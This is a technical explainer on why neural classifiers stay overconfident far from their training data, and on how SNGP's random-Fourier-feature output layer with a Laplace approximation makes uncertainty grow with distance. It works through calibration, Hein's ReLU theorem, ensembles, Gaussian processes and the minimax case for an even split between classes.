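# Distance-aware neural classifiers and random Fourier features: uncertainty far from the training data

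## Why ordinary classifiers stay confident far from their training data

A neural classifier is trained on labelled examples from a fixed list of classes. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is, so a network trained to separate cats from dogs also returns an answer for a picture of a pizza. This example comes from Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), which argues that larger models and datasets reduce this kind of problem but don't remove it.

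Given a photo of a pizza, a classifier trained on cats and dogs would ideally split the probability almost evenly between the two, so that users could disregard the output. Standard networks often put nearly all the probability on one class instead. One line of research tries to make uncertainty rise with distance from the training data by replacing the network's last layer with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random projections of the input. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known model of this kind, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP).

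### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Before it produces probabilities, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, since a number added to all of the logits cancels. With two classes the formula reduces to p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), so a gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The model's confidence is the largest probability.

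An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. For the cat-and-dog network, a fox is "near" OOD because it resembles the training pictures, and the pizza is "far" OOD.

Calibration and AUROC are two common ways to evaluate a model's confidence, and they can disagree. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC depends only on how inputs are ordered by an uncertainty score (say, 1 minus the confidence). It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

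In an example worked out here, a model gives every familiar input confidence 0.99, is right on 70% of them, and gives every OOD input confidence 0.95. Its AUROC for detecting OOD inputs is 1, because each OOD input gets lower confidence than every familiar one. But its ECE on familiar inputs is 0.29, and anyone who takes the 0.95 at face value will trust a wrong label on an OOD input. A second model gives every input confidence 0.7 and is right on 70% of familiar inputs. Its ECE on those inputs is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues point to an extreme version, a perfectly calibrated predictor that ignores its input and assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency.

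Real networks show the same split. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and then tested it on pictures of clothing. Mean confidence was 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on clothes. Confidence was nearly always higher on a digit than on a piece of clothing (AUROC 0.972), but 0.654 is still far above the 0.1 that an even split over ten digits would give. Their network for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, did worse on both measures when tested on house numbers, with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.850.

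### What a dense output layer measures

All the layers before the last form the feature extractor, h, which turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x). An ordinary ("dense") output layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. For two classes, the gap between the logits is

z₁ − z₂ = w · h(x) + b

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their constants. The decision boundary is the set of points where this gap is zero, a flat surface in feature space. By elementary geometry, the signed distance from h(x) to that surface is (w · h(x) + b) / ‖w‖. So the logit gap is ‖w‖ times the distance from the boundary, and confidence depends on that distance and on nothing else (worked out here, following the argument of Liu and colleagues).

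Training sets w, b and h, but this expression has no term for an input's distance from the training examples. Suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and the cats sit about 3 units from the boundary, where the model's confidence is roughly 0.95. A point 30 units out on the same side is about 27 units beyond the cats, yet the model gives it only about a 10⁻¹³ probability of not being a cat. A point on the boundary gets a probability of 0.5 even if many training examples surround it.

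### Confidence along a ray

Hein and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t and were by then the standard choice. They proved that, for almost any input x, the network's confidence at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows and moves the input outward along a ray from the origin.

The proof has two steps. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so after finitely many crossings the ray stays in one last region forever. There each logit has the form α · s_k + a_k, with a slope s_k that depends on the direction. If class 1 has the steepest slope, its probability is

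p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠1} exp(−α(s₁ − s_k) + a_k − a₁))

and every term in the sum shrinks exponentially as α grows. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues exclude this by assuming that no two classes share the same linear part in any region, and then ties occur only for a negligible set of directions. They call the condition very mild, which seems fair for a network that has learned anything.

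A two-class example, worked out for this report, shows how quickly confidence grows with distance. Suppose the training data lie within distance 1 of the origin and that, along some ray, the logits at distance r ≥ 1 are z₁ = 0.4r + 0.1 and z₂ = 0.1r − 0.1. The gap between them is 0.3r + 0.2.

| Distance r | z₁ | z₂ | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.961 |
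| 100 | 40.1 | 9.9 | 30.2 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The model is barely better than undecided at the edge of the data and almost certain a hundred times further out, though it has no more evidence there. Temperature scaling, a common calibration fix that divides all logits by a constant, only makes confidence rise more slowly with distance. With a divisor of 10, confidence is still 0.953 at distance 100, and it drops to 0.512 at distance 1, where the model's prediction might have been informative.

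The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise images by increasing factors until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images fell outside the valid pixel range, but after the researchers projected them back into it, each network still classified at least 98.7% of them with confidence above 95%. Training the networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise raised the factor to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits. This training could not eliminate the effect, because the retrained networks were still piecewise linear.

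### What later work changed

The theorem still holds for the networks it covers, and much of the later work extends it. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, showed that under similar conditions the result holds even when only a single feature grows, which is a realistic concern for tables of hospital measurements. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the argument to forecasts in which the growing input is time. Ulmer and Cinà had left open whether GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, behaves the same way. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce x² on an interval, and outside it the outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions. This was a regression experiment, but unbounded linear growth is also what drives a classifier's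 confidence to 1.

Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations separately for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide regression network bounded at any distance from the training data. In a classifier, however, bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995. A Bayesian treatment of the weights can also keep the confidence from approaching 1 as distance grows, and *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) describes a method that lowers its limit to an even split between the classes.

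The most serious qualification comes from experiments by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they trained image and text networks on eight datasets and measured their outputs on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the overall class frequencies, which is a very cautious prediction. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs fit poorly with the directions the later weight matrices respond to, so the features shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

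This does not contradict Hein's theorem, which concerns inputs that grow along a ray. A rotated digit or a sketch of a dog is unfamiliar but of ordinary size. Hein's own digit network had a mean confidence of only 0.463 on smoothed noise, yet modestly scaling uniform noise raised its confidence to 99.9%. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to mislead the network), and they do not claim to know when the drift is reliable. So an ordinary classifier will often be less confident on strange images, sometimes usefully so, but nothing in its output layer makes this happen.

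### Why averaging several networks need not help

A popular way to improve uncertainty estimates is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The hope is that the members of this ensemble agree where there was training data and disagree elsewhere. But each member is a piecewise linear network, which puts almost all its probability on a single class far out along a ray. If all five members of an ensemble predict "cat", the average probability of "cat" tends to 1. If four predict "cat" and one predicts "dog", it tends to 0.8, and is 0.8 at both distance 1,000 and distance 1,000,000 (worked out here).

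Ulmer and Cinà proved a general result for ensembles of ReLU classifiers and for dropout, which makes many variants of one network by switching units off at random. As the value of a feature grows, the usual uncertainty scores, including the variance between members and the entropy of the averaged prediction, settle at fixed values that depend on how much the members differ. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant certainty, while an ensemble trained to encourage diversity showed much less of this.

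Ensemble members may agree far from the data because they share an architecture and a training set, and the trend at the edge of the data largely determines how each one extrapolates. Rocha and colleagues measured this in a regression task where the true function falls off with the square of the radius. At radii outside the training range, their ensemble's error was 2.42, but the disagreement among its members was only 0.09 times that. There is also some doubt about what disagreement measures. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied simplified networks with random, untrained hidden units and more parameters than data points. They found that the variance between members equals the expected squared difference between one member and an infinitely wide model. In that setting, the variance reflects how extra capacity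 would change the predictions, rather than a shortage of nearby data.

### Gaussian processes

Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier's predictions can approach an even split between classes far from its training data. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one centred on each training point x_l. If the nearest training point is at distance r, the gap between any two logits is at most A · exp(−γr²), where A depends only on the weights. With two classes, A = 10 and γ = 1, the confidence at r = 2.5 cannot exceed 0.505 (calculated here). To behave this way, a classifier's output has to depend on distances to the training points.

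A Gaussian process (GP) has this dependence and supplies a measure of uncertainty as well. It is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the prior describes which functions are plausible: the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero, and a kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. The most common choice is the RBF kernel,

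k(x, x') = σ² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

which treats nearby inputs as having similar values and distant ones as unrelated. The length-scale ℓ sets what counts as nearby, and the output scale σ² is the variance of the function at any single input before training.

Data then narrow the distribution. Suppose there are n training inputs with observed values y, each carrying random noise of variance s². Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, k\* the list of kernel values between a new input x\* and each training input, and I the identity matrix. The function's value at x\* then has a normal distribution with

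posterior mean: m(x\*) = k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance: v(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k\*

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is its prior value, σ² for the RBF kernel, minus an amount that depends on how similar x\* is to the training inputs. For a fixed kernel, the variance therefore depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the observed values y.

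This example, calculated for this report, has one training point at the origin with observed value 1, and uses σ² = 1, ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.1. At distance r, the mean is exp(−r²/2) / 1.1 and the variance is 1 − exp(−r²) / 1.1. The mean and variance are 0.91 and 0.09 at the training point, 0.55 and 0.67 at distance 1, and 0.01 and 0.9999 at distance 3.

The same happens with any number of training points. Far from all of them, every entry of k\* goes to zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance returns to σ². If the function is the logit gap of a two-class classifier, a mean of zero corresponds to equal probabilities for the two classes, whereas the ReLU network in the table above was almost certain of one class. Classification needs a further approximation because class labels are not noisy measurements of a logit. The exact calculation also requires inverting an n × n matrix, which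 takes time that grows with the cube of n. A layer of random Fourier features avoids this inversion.

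## What distance awareness means and when it is wanted

Liu and colleagues use the term distance awareness for what the Gaussian process does in these examples: its uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training data. Their formal definition requires some summary u(x) of the model's uncertainty at an input x, such as the variance or the entropy of its prediction (entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely), that satisfies

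u(x) = v(d(x))

Here v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the average distance from x to the training data. The distance can be any measure that suits the data, such as difference in meaning for sentences.

The definition, taken literally, admits models that nobody would call distance aware. A constant function is monotonic, so a classifier that is equally uncertain about everything qualifies, and so does one whose confidence rises with distance. Requiring v to increase excludes both, but the average in d(x) is a bigger problem.

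### A ring of training data

Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius R (an example worked out here). Every one of them is at distance R from the centre, so the average distance from the centre is R. From a point on the circle, a training input at angle θ further round is at distance 2R sin(θ/2), and the average over all angles is

(1/2π) ∫₀^2π 2R sin(θ/2) dθ = 4R/π ≈ 1.27R

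By this measure the empty centre of the ring is closer to the data than any other point in the plane, including the data points themselves, because the average distance is convex (bowl-shaped) and symmetric about the centre. A model whose uncertainty increased with d(x) would therefore be most certain at the centre, where there is no training data.

The first paper on SNGP, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), used the average squared distance from an input x to the training data. This doesn't help because, for ordinary Euclidean distance, that average equals ‖x − μ‖² plus a constant, where μ is the mean of the training inputs. It therefore depends only on how far x is from μ, even if there is no data near μ.

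An RBF Gaussian process ranks the two places the other way round, provided that its length-scale is well below R. Put n training points at equal spacings around the circle. Each has the same kernel value with the centre, c = σ² exp(−R²/2ℓ²), and by symmetry every row of the kernel table K has the same sum S. The formula for the posterior variance then reduces to

v(centre) = σ² − nc² / (S + s²)

The length-scale ℓ determines whether the hole in the data counts as unfamiliar. For n = 16, R = 1, σ² = 1 and s² = 0.1, setting ℓ = 0.25 gives c = 0.0003 and S = 1.61. The variance is then 0.999999 at the centre and, by the full formula, 0.09 at a training point. With ℓ = 2, the variance is 0.023 at the centre and 0.025 at a training point, so predictions are slightly more certain in the middle of the ring than on it.

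### Which distance the models follow

*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) replaced the average with the distance to the nearest training point. That distance is 0 on the ring and R at its centre, which agrees with the Gaussian process when the length-scale is short.

The match isn't exact. Suppose the training points lie on a line at 0, 20 and 22, with ℓ = 1 and the other settings as before (calculated here). The inputs 1 and 21 are both at distance 1 from their nearest training point, but the variance is 0.67 at 1 and only 0.40 at 21, which has a training point on either side. The variance depends on how many training points lie within a few length-scales and how they are arranged, rather than on any single distance.

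Ataei and his co-authors also proposed measuring distance awareness by sampling test points and counting how often uncertainty rises in the direction leading away from the nearest training point. Their own method, which estimates the error of spline networks (networks built from piecewise polynomials), scored about 85% in later experiments. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) traced the failures to the way the method handles each coordinate separately. With data at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the method's interpolation error also falls to zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there is no data. A correction raised the score to 98–99%, matching a Gaussian process.

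*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) points out that SNGP measures distance between learned features h(x), so its uncertainty follows distance between inputs only as far as the hidden layers preserve it. The paper used a looser standard, that variance should be smallest close to the training data and grow with distance from it. On three clusters of 200 points in a plane, SNGP met this standard, as did two methods that add a variance estimate to a network after training. So SNGP's special training isn't the only way to get this behaviour on an easy problem.

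### The case for an even split

Why should a classifier be uncertain far from its data at all? Liu and colleagues give a minimax argument, which recommends the prediction whose worst possible result is least bad. It has three premises:

- Outside the training domain, the true label probabilities may be anything.
- The loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model reports the true probabilities.
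- The model should minimise its worst-case expected loss.

The model should use its learned predictions inside the training domain and give each of the K classes probability 1/K outside it.

The proof is short for two classes and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Let q be the probability the model gives class 1. The loss is 2(1 − q)² if class 1 turns out to be right and 2q² if class 2 does. If the true probability of class 1 is t, the expected loss is

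2t(1 − q)² + 2(1 − t)q²

This expected loss is smallest at q = t, so the score is strictly proper. For a fixed q it is linear in t, so its maximum is at t = 0 or t = 1 and equals the larger of 2q² and 2(1 − q)². Both are 0.5 at q = 1/2, and any other q makes one of them larger. For example, a prediction of 0.99 risks a loss of 1.96.

For more classes and other scores, the argument relies on a theorem from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004). Under fairly general conditions, the minimax prediction is the one with the highest entropy among those that the available knowledge allows. If nothing is known about the labels, that prediction gives every class the same probability. The theorem covers the Bregman scores, a family that includes the Brier score and the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers.

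It may also be uncertain whether an input belongs to the training domain. The recommended prediction is then an average of the model's prediction and a uniform one, weighted by the probability that the input is inside or outside the domain. If a cat-and-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, but there is only a 25% chance that the picture comes from the training domain, the recommended probability of "cat" is 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.62.

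This formula includes the probability that an input belongs to the domain, but it does not include distance. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) found it confusing that the best prediction should depend on the unknown truth. The 2022 paper's appendix explains that the proof takes the domain probability as known. It also describes distance awareness as a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates, which is more than the proof establishes. The model needs some estimate of whether an input belongs to the domain. Distance is a natural basis for that estimate, but a model of the training inputs' density could in principle also serve.

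### How well the premises hold

The assumption that labels may be anything is the weakest of the three. Liu and colleagues concede that it fails when a classifier that knows trucks but not pickups is shown a pickup, because the sensible answer is "truck" rather than an even split over all the classes. It also fails when a digit classifier is shown the letter B, which might well be a badly written 8 but is very unlikely to be a 2.

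Partial knowledge of this kind changes the minimax prediction. Suppose that in the two-class problem the probability t of class 1 is known to be at least 0.7 (worked out here). For any prediction q above 1/2, the expected loss falls as t rises, so the worst case is t = 0.7. The loss there is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.42. Any q of 1/2 or less has a worst-case loss of at least 0.5, so the minimax prediction is 0.7, the value closest to 1/2 that fits what is known.

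Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two ways in which inputs can differ from the training data, and the premise fits neither very well. Some inputs look different but keep a label the model knows, such as a cartoon cat shown to a classifier trained on photographs, or images from a hospital's new scanner. An even split then discards knowledge that may still be valid. Other inputs belong to a class the model has never seen. A pizza has no true probability of being "cat" or "dog", so the scoring rule doesn't apply. An even split still makes sense as a practical warning to disregard the output, but the theorem doesn't justify that use.

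The scoring rule also has to treat the classes alike, which strict properness doesn't guarantee. For example, suppose we add a fixed loss of 1 to the Brier score whenever class 1 is the truth, perhaps because class 1 is an illness that does harm even when the model predicts it. The extra loss doesn't depend on q, so the score is still strictly proper, but the two worst cases become 2(1 − q)² + 1 and 2q², which are equal at q = 0.75 (worked out here). The SNGP paper uses a form of Bregman score that applies the same function to every class, which rules out this kind of asymmetry.

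Guarding against the worst case is a separate decision, which Grünwald and Dawid expressly decline to advocate or criticise. Whether it reduces the loss depends on how accurate the classifier is on unfamiliar inputs. If a two-class model gives such inputs confidence 0.9 and is right about 90% of them, its average Brier loss is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a cautious even split. If it is right about only 10%, its loss is 1.46 (calculated here). Caution makes sense when the second possibility is realistic and errors are serious. It can increase the loss for a model that usually classifies cartoon cats or images from new scanners correctly.

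Another 2020 reviewer was not convinced that distance should decide uncertainty. The reviewer argued that deep learning succeeds largely because it transforms the input space, so it seemed odd to value a network for preserving the original distances. The authors replied that an input that looks different from the training data should intuitively get high uncertainty, that this view is widespread in the literature, and that SNGP's results in detecting OOD inputs supported it. They added that a network can separate useful features from noise and still preserve meaningful distances. Widespread agreement is weak support for a premise, so the case for distance awareness depends mainly on the minimax argument and the benchmarks.

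### Unfamiliar inputs, borderline inputs and noisy labels

Liu and colleagues recommend judging uncertainty by distance from the decision boundary when test inputs come from the same source as the training data and the aim is to find ambiguous ones. They recommend distance from the training data when the source may change and the worst errors matter most. Label noise is a separate issue.

A one-dimensional example (constructed here) shows how the three differ. Cats lie around −3, dogs around +3, and the boundary is at 0, where there is no training data. An input at 0 should get a probability of 0.5 because the training data doesn't show which animal it is, and a few labelled examples there might resolve this. If we add 1,000 blurred photographs at 0, half labelled "cat" and half "dog", the right probability is still 0.5, but the input is no longer unfamiliar, and more examples of the same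 kind would only confirm that the labels are split. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

Noise can also occur far from the boundary. If annotators mislabel 10% of clear cat photographs at random, the best estimate of the probability that an input at −3 is labelled "cat" is 0.9, although the boundary hasn't moved. An input at 30 is unfamiliar even though it is far from the boundary.

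A Gaussian process gives 0.5 at the boundary with or without the blurred photographs, so the entropy of its class probabilities is the same in both cases. But the posterior variance of the logit is close to zero with the photographs and close to σ² without them. This variance can't be recovered from the class probabilities, so it isn't strictly a summary of the prediction under the definition. An application that keeps only the final probabilities therefore can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar but ambiguous one.

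Li and colleagues turn this into a general objection to using classifiers for OOD detection. A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs because they are ambiguous, and confident about inputs from a class it has never seen. They think distance between features is also the wrong quantity. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A score based on the distance from each class's typical features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. An input from a new source can still lie close to the training data in feature space, the only space in which the output layer measures distance.

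### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

A third NeurIPS reviewer doubted that Euclidean distance, which SNGP's weight constraint seems to imply, is reasonable for images. The authors replied that their theory allows other distance measures, and that SNGP would probably not have recognised unfamiliar images so well if it preserved only pixel distance.

Euclidean distance can be a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing, as an example worked out here illustrates. If a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels is filled with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes all 784 pixels. The distance between the two versions is √784 = 28, the largest possible, although both show the same stripes. Filling in ten pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, but the distance is only √10, about 3.2.

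Liu and colleagues use the term distance contraction for cases where two inputs differ less in meaning than on the surface, such as a photograph with and without noise, or two sentences that make the same point in different words. They call the opposite distance expansion. It is common in language, where the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Both can occur in one dataset, and which one applies depends on the example and the direction of the change.

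According to the paper, a network that preserves surface distance still preserves distance in meaning to some extent. Suppose that the distance between two inputs' features is always between L₁ and L₂ times their surface distance, and let ρ be the ratio of their distance in meaning to their surface distance. (ρ is below 1 under contraction, though the paper's definition describes it as high.) Then the feature distance is between L₁/ρ and L₂/ρ times the distance in meaning. As long as ρ is neither zero nor infinite, inputs that differ in meaning can't have identical features.

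This is a weak guarantee. Suppose ρ is 0.01 for camera noise and 10 for an inserted "not". Even a network that preserves surface distance perfectly (L₁ = L₂ = 1) then moves the features 100 units for each unit of change in meaning from the noise, and 0.1 units for each unit from the "not". An output layer that measures feature distance would be a thousand times more sensitive to the noise, which matters less (worked out here). To do better, the network has to shrink some surface distances and stretch others.

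It also needs some standard for which differences count. An appendix to the paper sketches a distance in meaning as a weighted sum over attributes such as colour, camera angle and the objects shown. A domain expert could choose the weights to suit the task. Camera angle is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cat, but it matters to a robot that has to pick something up. Data augmentation can supply such knowledge by training a network on altered copies of its examples. For instance, rotated copies with the same label teach the network to ignore rotation. The paper predicts that this will work best near the training examples. Spectral normalization, the constraint that SNGP places on its hidden layers, applies everywhere and needs no expert, but it puts the same loose limits on every direction of change, meaningful or not.

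## How random Fourier features give the output layer a distance-based uncertainty

An exact Gaussian process on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would have to invert a kernel table with 2.5 billion entries, which would take up 20 gigabytes in double precision. Inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁴ operations (worked out here), because the work grows with the cube of the number of training points. Inside a neural network, an exact method would also have to rebuild the table at every training step, because the kernel compares features h(x) that change at each step.

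Liu and colleagues reduce this computation with random Fourier features and handle class labels with the Laplace approximation, both much older than SNGP. They wanted a simple layer that fits into ordinary training code, rather than a closer approximation to an exact GP.

### A kernel as an average of cosines

Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), proposed mapping each input to a list of random features whose inner products approximate a chosen kernel. Fast linear methods applied to these features can then approximate a kernel method. The kernel must be shift-invariant, meaning it depends only on the difference x − x' between two inputs. By Bochner's theorem, any continuous shift-invariant kernel is, up to a constant factor, the average of cos(ω · (x − x')) over some probability distribution of frequencies ω. For the RBF kernel with length scale ℓ,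 each coordinate of ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/ℓ.

This can be checked in a few lines. Let δ = ‖x − x'‖. The product ω · (x − x') is normal with mean 0 and variance δ²/ℓ², so it has the same distribution as tδ, where t is a single normal number with standard deviation 1/ℓ. Call the average cosine g(δ) = E[cos(tδ)]. Its derivative is

g'(δ) = −E[t sin(tδ)]

For a normal t with mean 0 and variance 1/ℓ², integration by parts gives E[t f(t)] = E[f'(t)] / ℓ². With f(t) = sin(tδ), this turns the derivative into

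g'(δ) = −(δ/ℓ²) g(δ)

Since g(0) = 1, the solution is g(δ) = exp(−δ²/2ℓ²), which is the RBF kernel with σ² = 1.

The table below, calculated for this report, uses ℓ = 1 and four frequencies spread evenly through the distribution. The signs of the frequencies don't matter because cos(−a) = cos(a).

| Distance δ | ω = 0.16 | ω = 0.49 | ω = 0.89 | ω = 1.53 | Average | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
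| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.77 | −0.26 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The cosines are all near 1 when two points are close, but they differ in sign and largely cancel when the points are far apart. A shorter length-scale means higher frequencies, so the cosines start to cancel at a smaller distance.

### From cosines to features

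A feature has to be computable from one input alone, whereas cos(ω · (x − x')) needs both. Rahimi and Recht's method gets around this by adding a random phase. It draws D frequencies w₁, …, w_D from the normal distribution above and D phases b₁, …, b_D evenly from 0 to 2π, and defines

φ_j(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(w_j · x + b_j)

In matrix form, φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(Wx + b). The average inner product of two such lists follows from the identity

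2 cos(A) cos(B) = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

with A = w_j · x + b_j and B = w_j · x' + b_j. The phase cancels in A − B, which leaves w_j · (x − x'). It appears twice in A + B, so averaging over all phases makes that term zero. Therefore

E[φ_j(x) φ_j(x')] = (2σ²/D) · ½ · E[cos(w_j · (x − x'))] = (σ²/D) exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2ℓ²)

and the sum over all D features is

E[φ(x) · φ(x')] = σ² exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2ℓ²) = k(x, x')

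Without the phase, the cos(A + B) term would remain, and the similarity of two points would depend on where they lie relative to the origin. The identity is exact on average for any D, but a single draw of frequencies only approximates the kernel, with an error that shrinks as D grows.

A weighted sum of these features, g(x) = φ(x) · β, is a Gaussian process if the D weights in β are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, written β ~ N(0, I). The covariance between g(x) and g(x') is then φ(x) · φ(x'), which is approximately k(x, x'). Fitting the GP means finding a distribution over the D weights, and D doesn't depend on the number of training points.

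### The SNGP output layer

SNGP applies these features to the output of the hidden layers:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(W h(x) + b)

The logit for class k is φ(x) · β_k. W and b keep the random values they start with, while gradient descent trains the output weights β and all the hidden layers together. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus ½‖β‖², the penalty that corresponds to the prior N(0, I). (The 2022 paper uses the symbol τ for the prior's variance in the loss and for its inverse in the posterior. With this prior both equal 1.)

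Freezing W keeps the kernel fixed. Sparse-spectrum GPs use the same features but learn the frequencies from data. *Random Fourier Features → SSGP → VSSGP*, a software notebook, fits three models with trainable frequencies to noisy samples of sin(3πx), leaving a gap in the data between −0.2 and 0.4. Each has 64 frequencies:

| Model | Mean squared error | Estimated noise (true value 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
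| Single best values for frequencies and weights | 0.132 | none |
| Sparse-spectrum GP, which averages over the weights | 0.081 | 0.046 |
| Variational version, which averages over the frequencies too | 0.016 | 0.40 |

The sparse-spectrum GP's uncertainty widened across the gap, as it should. The variational version followed the curve best but overestimated the noise eightfold. These are single runs on a toy problem, with no frozen-frequency model for comparison, so they don't show what SNGP loses by freezing W.

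Learning the frequencies can weaken distance awareness, though, because distant points become dissimilar only when the frequencies are spread out. If training moved every frequency to 3π, the one that generated the data, the kernel would become σ² cos(3πδ), which returns to its maximum whenever δ is a multiple of 2/3. The model would then be as certain at those distances from a training point as at the point itself (worked out here).

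Some networks also use Fourier features to encode their inputs. For instance, a network that maps a pixel's coordinates to its colour often receives sines and cosines of the coordinates, which help it represent fine detail. The layers after the encoding are ordinary trained layers, usually with a dense output layer, so this encoding doesn't provide a posterior variance.

### The Laplace approximation

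In GP regression with normal noise, the posterior for β is normal. With class labels it isn't, because each label depends on β through the nonlinear function that turns logits into probabilities. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered there, whose log density has the same curvature at that point. Williams and Barber (1998) used this approximation for GP classifiers in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*.

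Take two classes and a single logit g_i = φ_i · β for training example i, where φ_i is short for φ(x_i), y_i is 1 or 0, and p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−g_i)) is the predicted probability of class 1. The first derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to g_i is p_i − y_i, and the second is p_i(1 − p_i). By the chain rule, the example adds p_i(1 − p_i)φ_iφ_iᵀ to the curvature with respect to β, and the prior adds the identity matrix. The total is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance of β:

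Λ = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The posterior variance of the logit at a new input is then

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x)

The Laplace approximation is close to exact in the smallest possible case. With one feature equal to 1 and one example of class 1, it gives β a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.81, while the exact values are 0.41 and 0.83 (calculated here). It can be less accurate on larger problems. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found that expectation propagation, a competing method, was more accurate than Laplace, both in theory and in experiments. Liu and colleagues chose Laplace for its simplicity and its closed formula for the variance. They also note that it becomes exact as the amount of data grows, since the number of weights is fixed. That result assumes the features φ are given, but SNGP learns them from the same data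 and keeps a single best estimate of the hidden layers, so the variance reflects only uncertainty about β.

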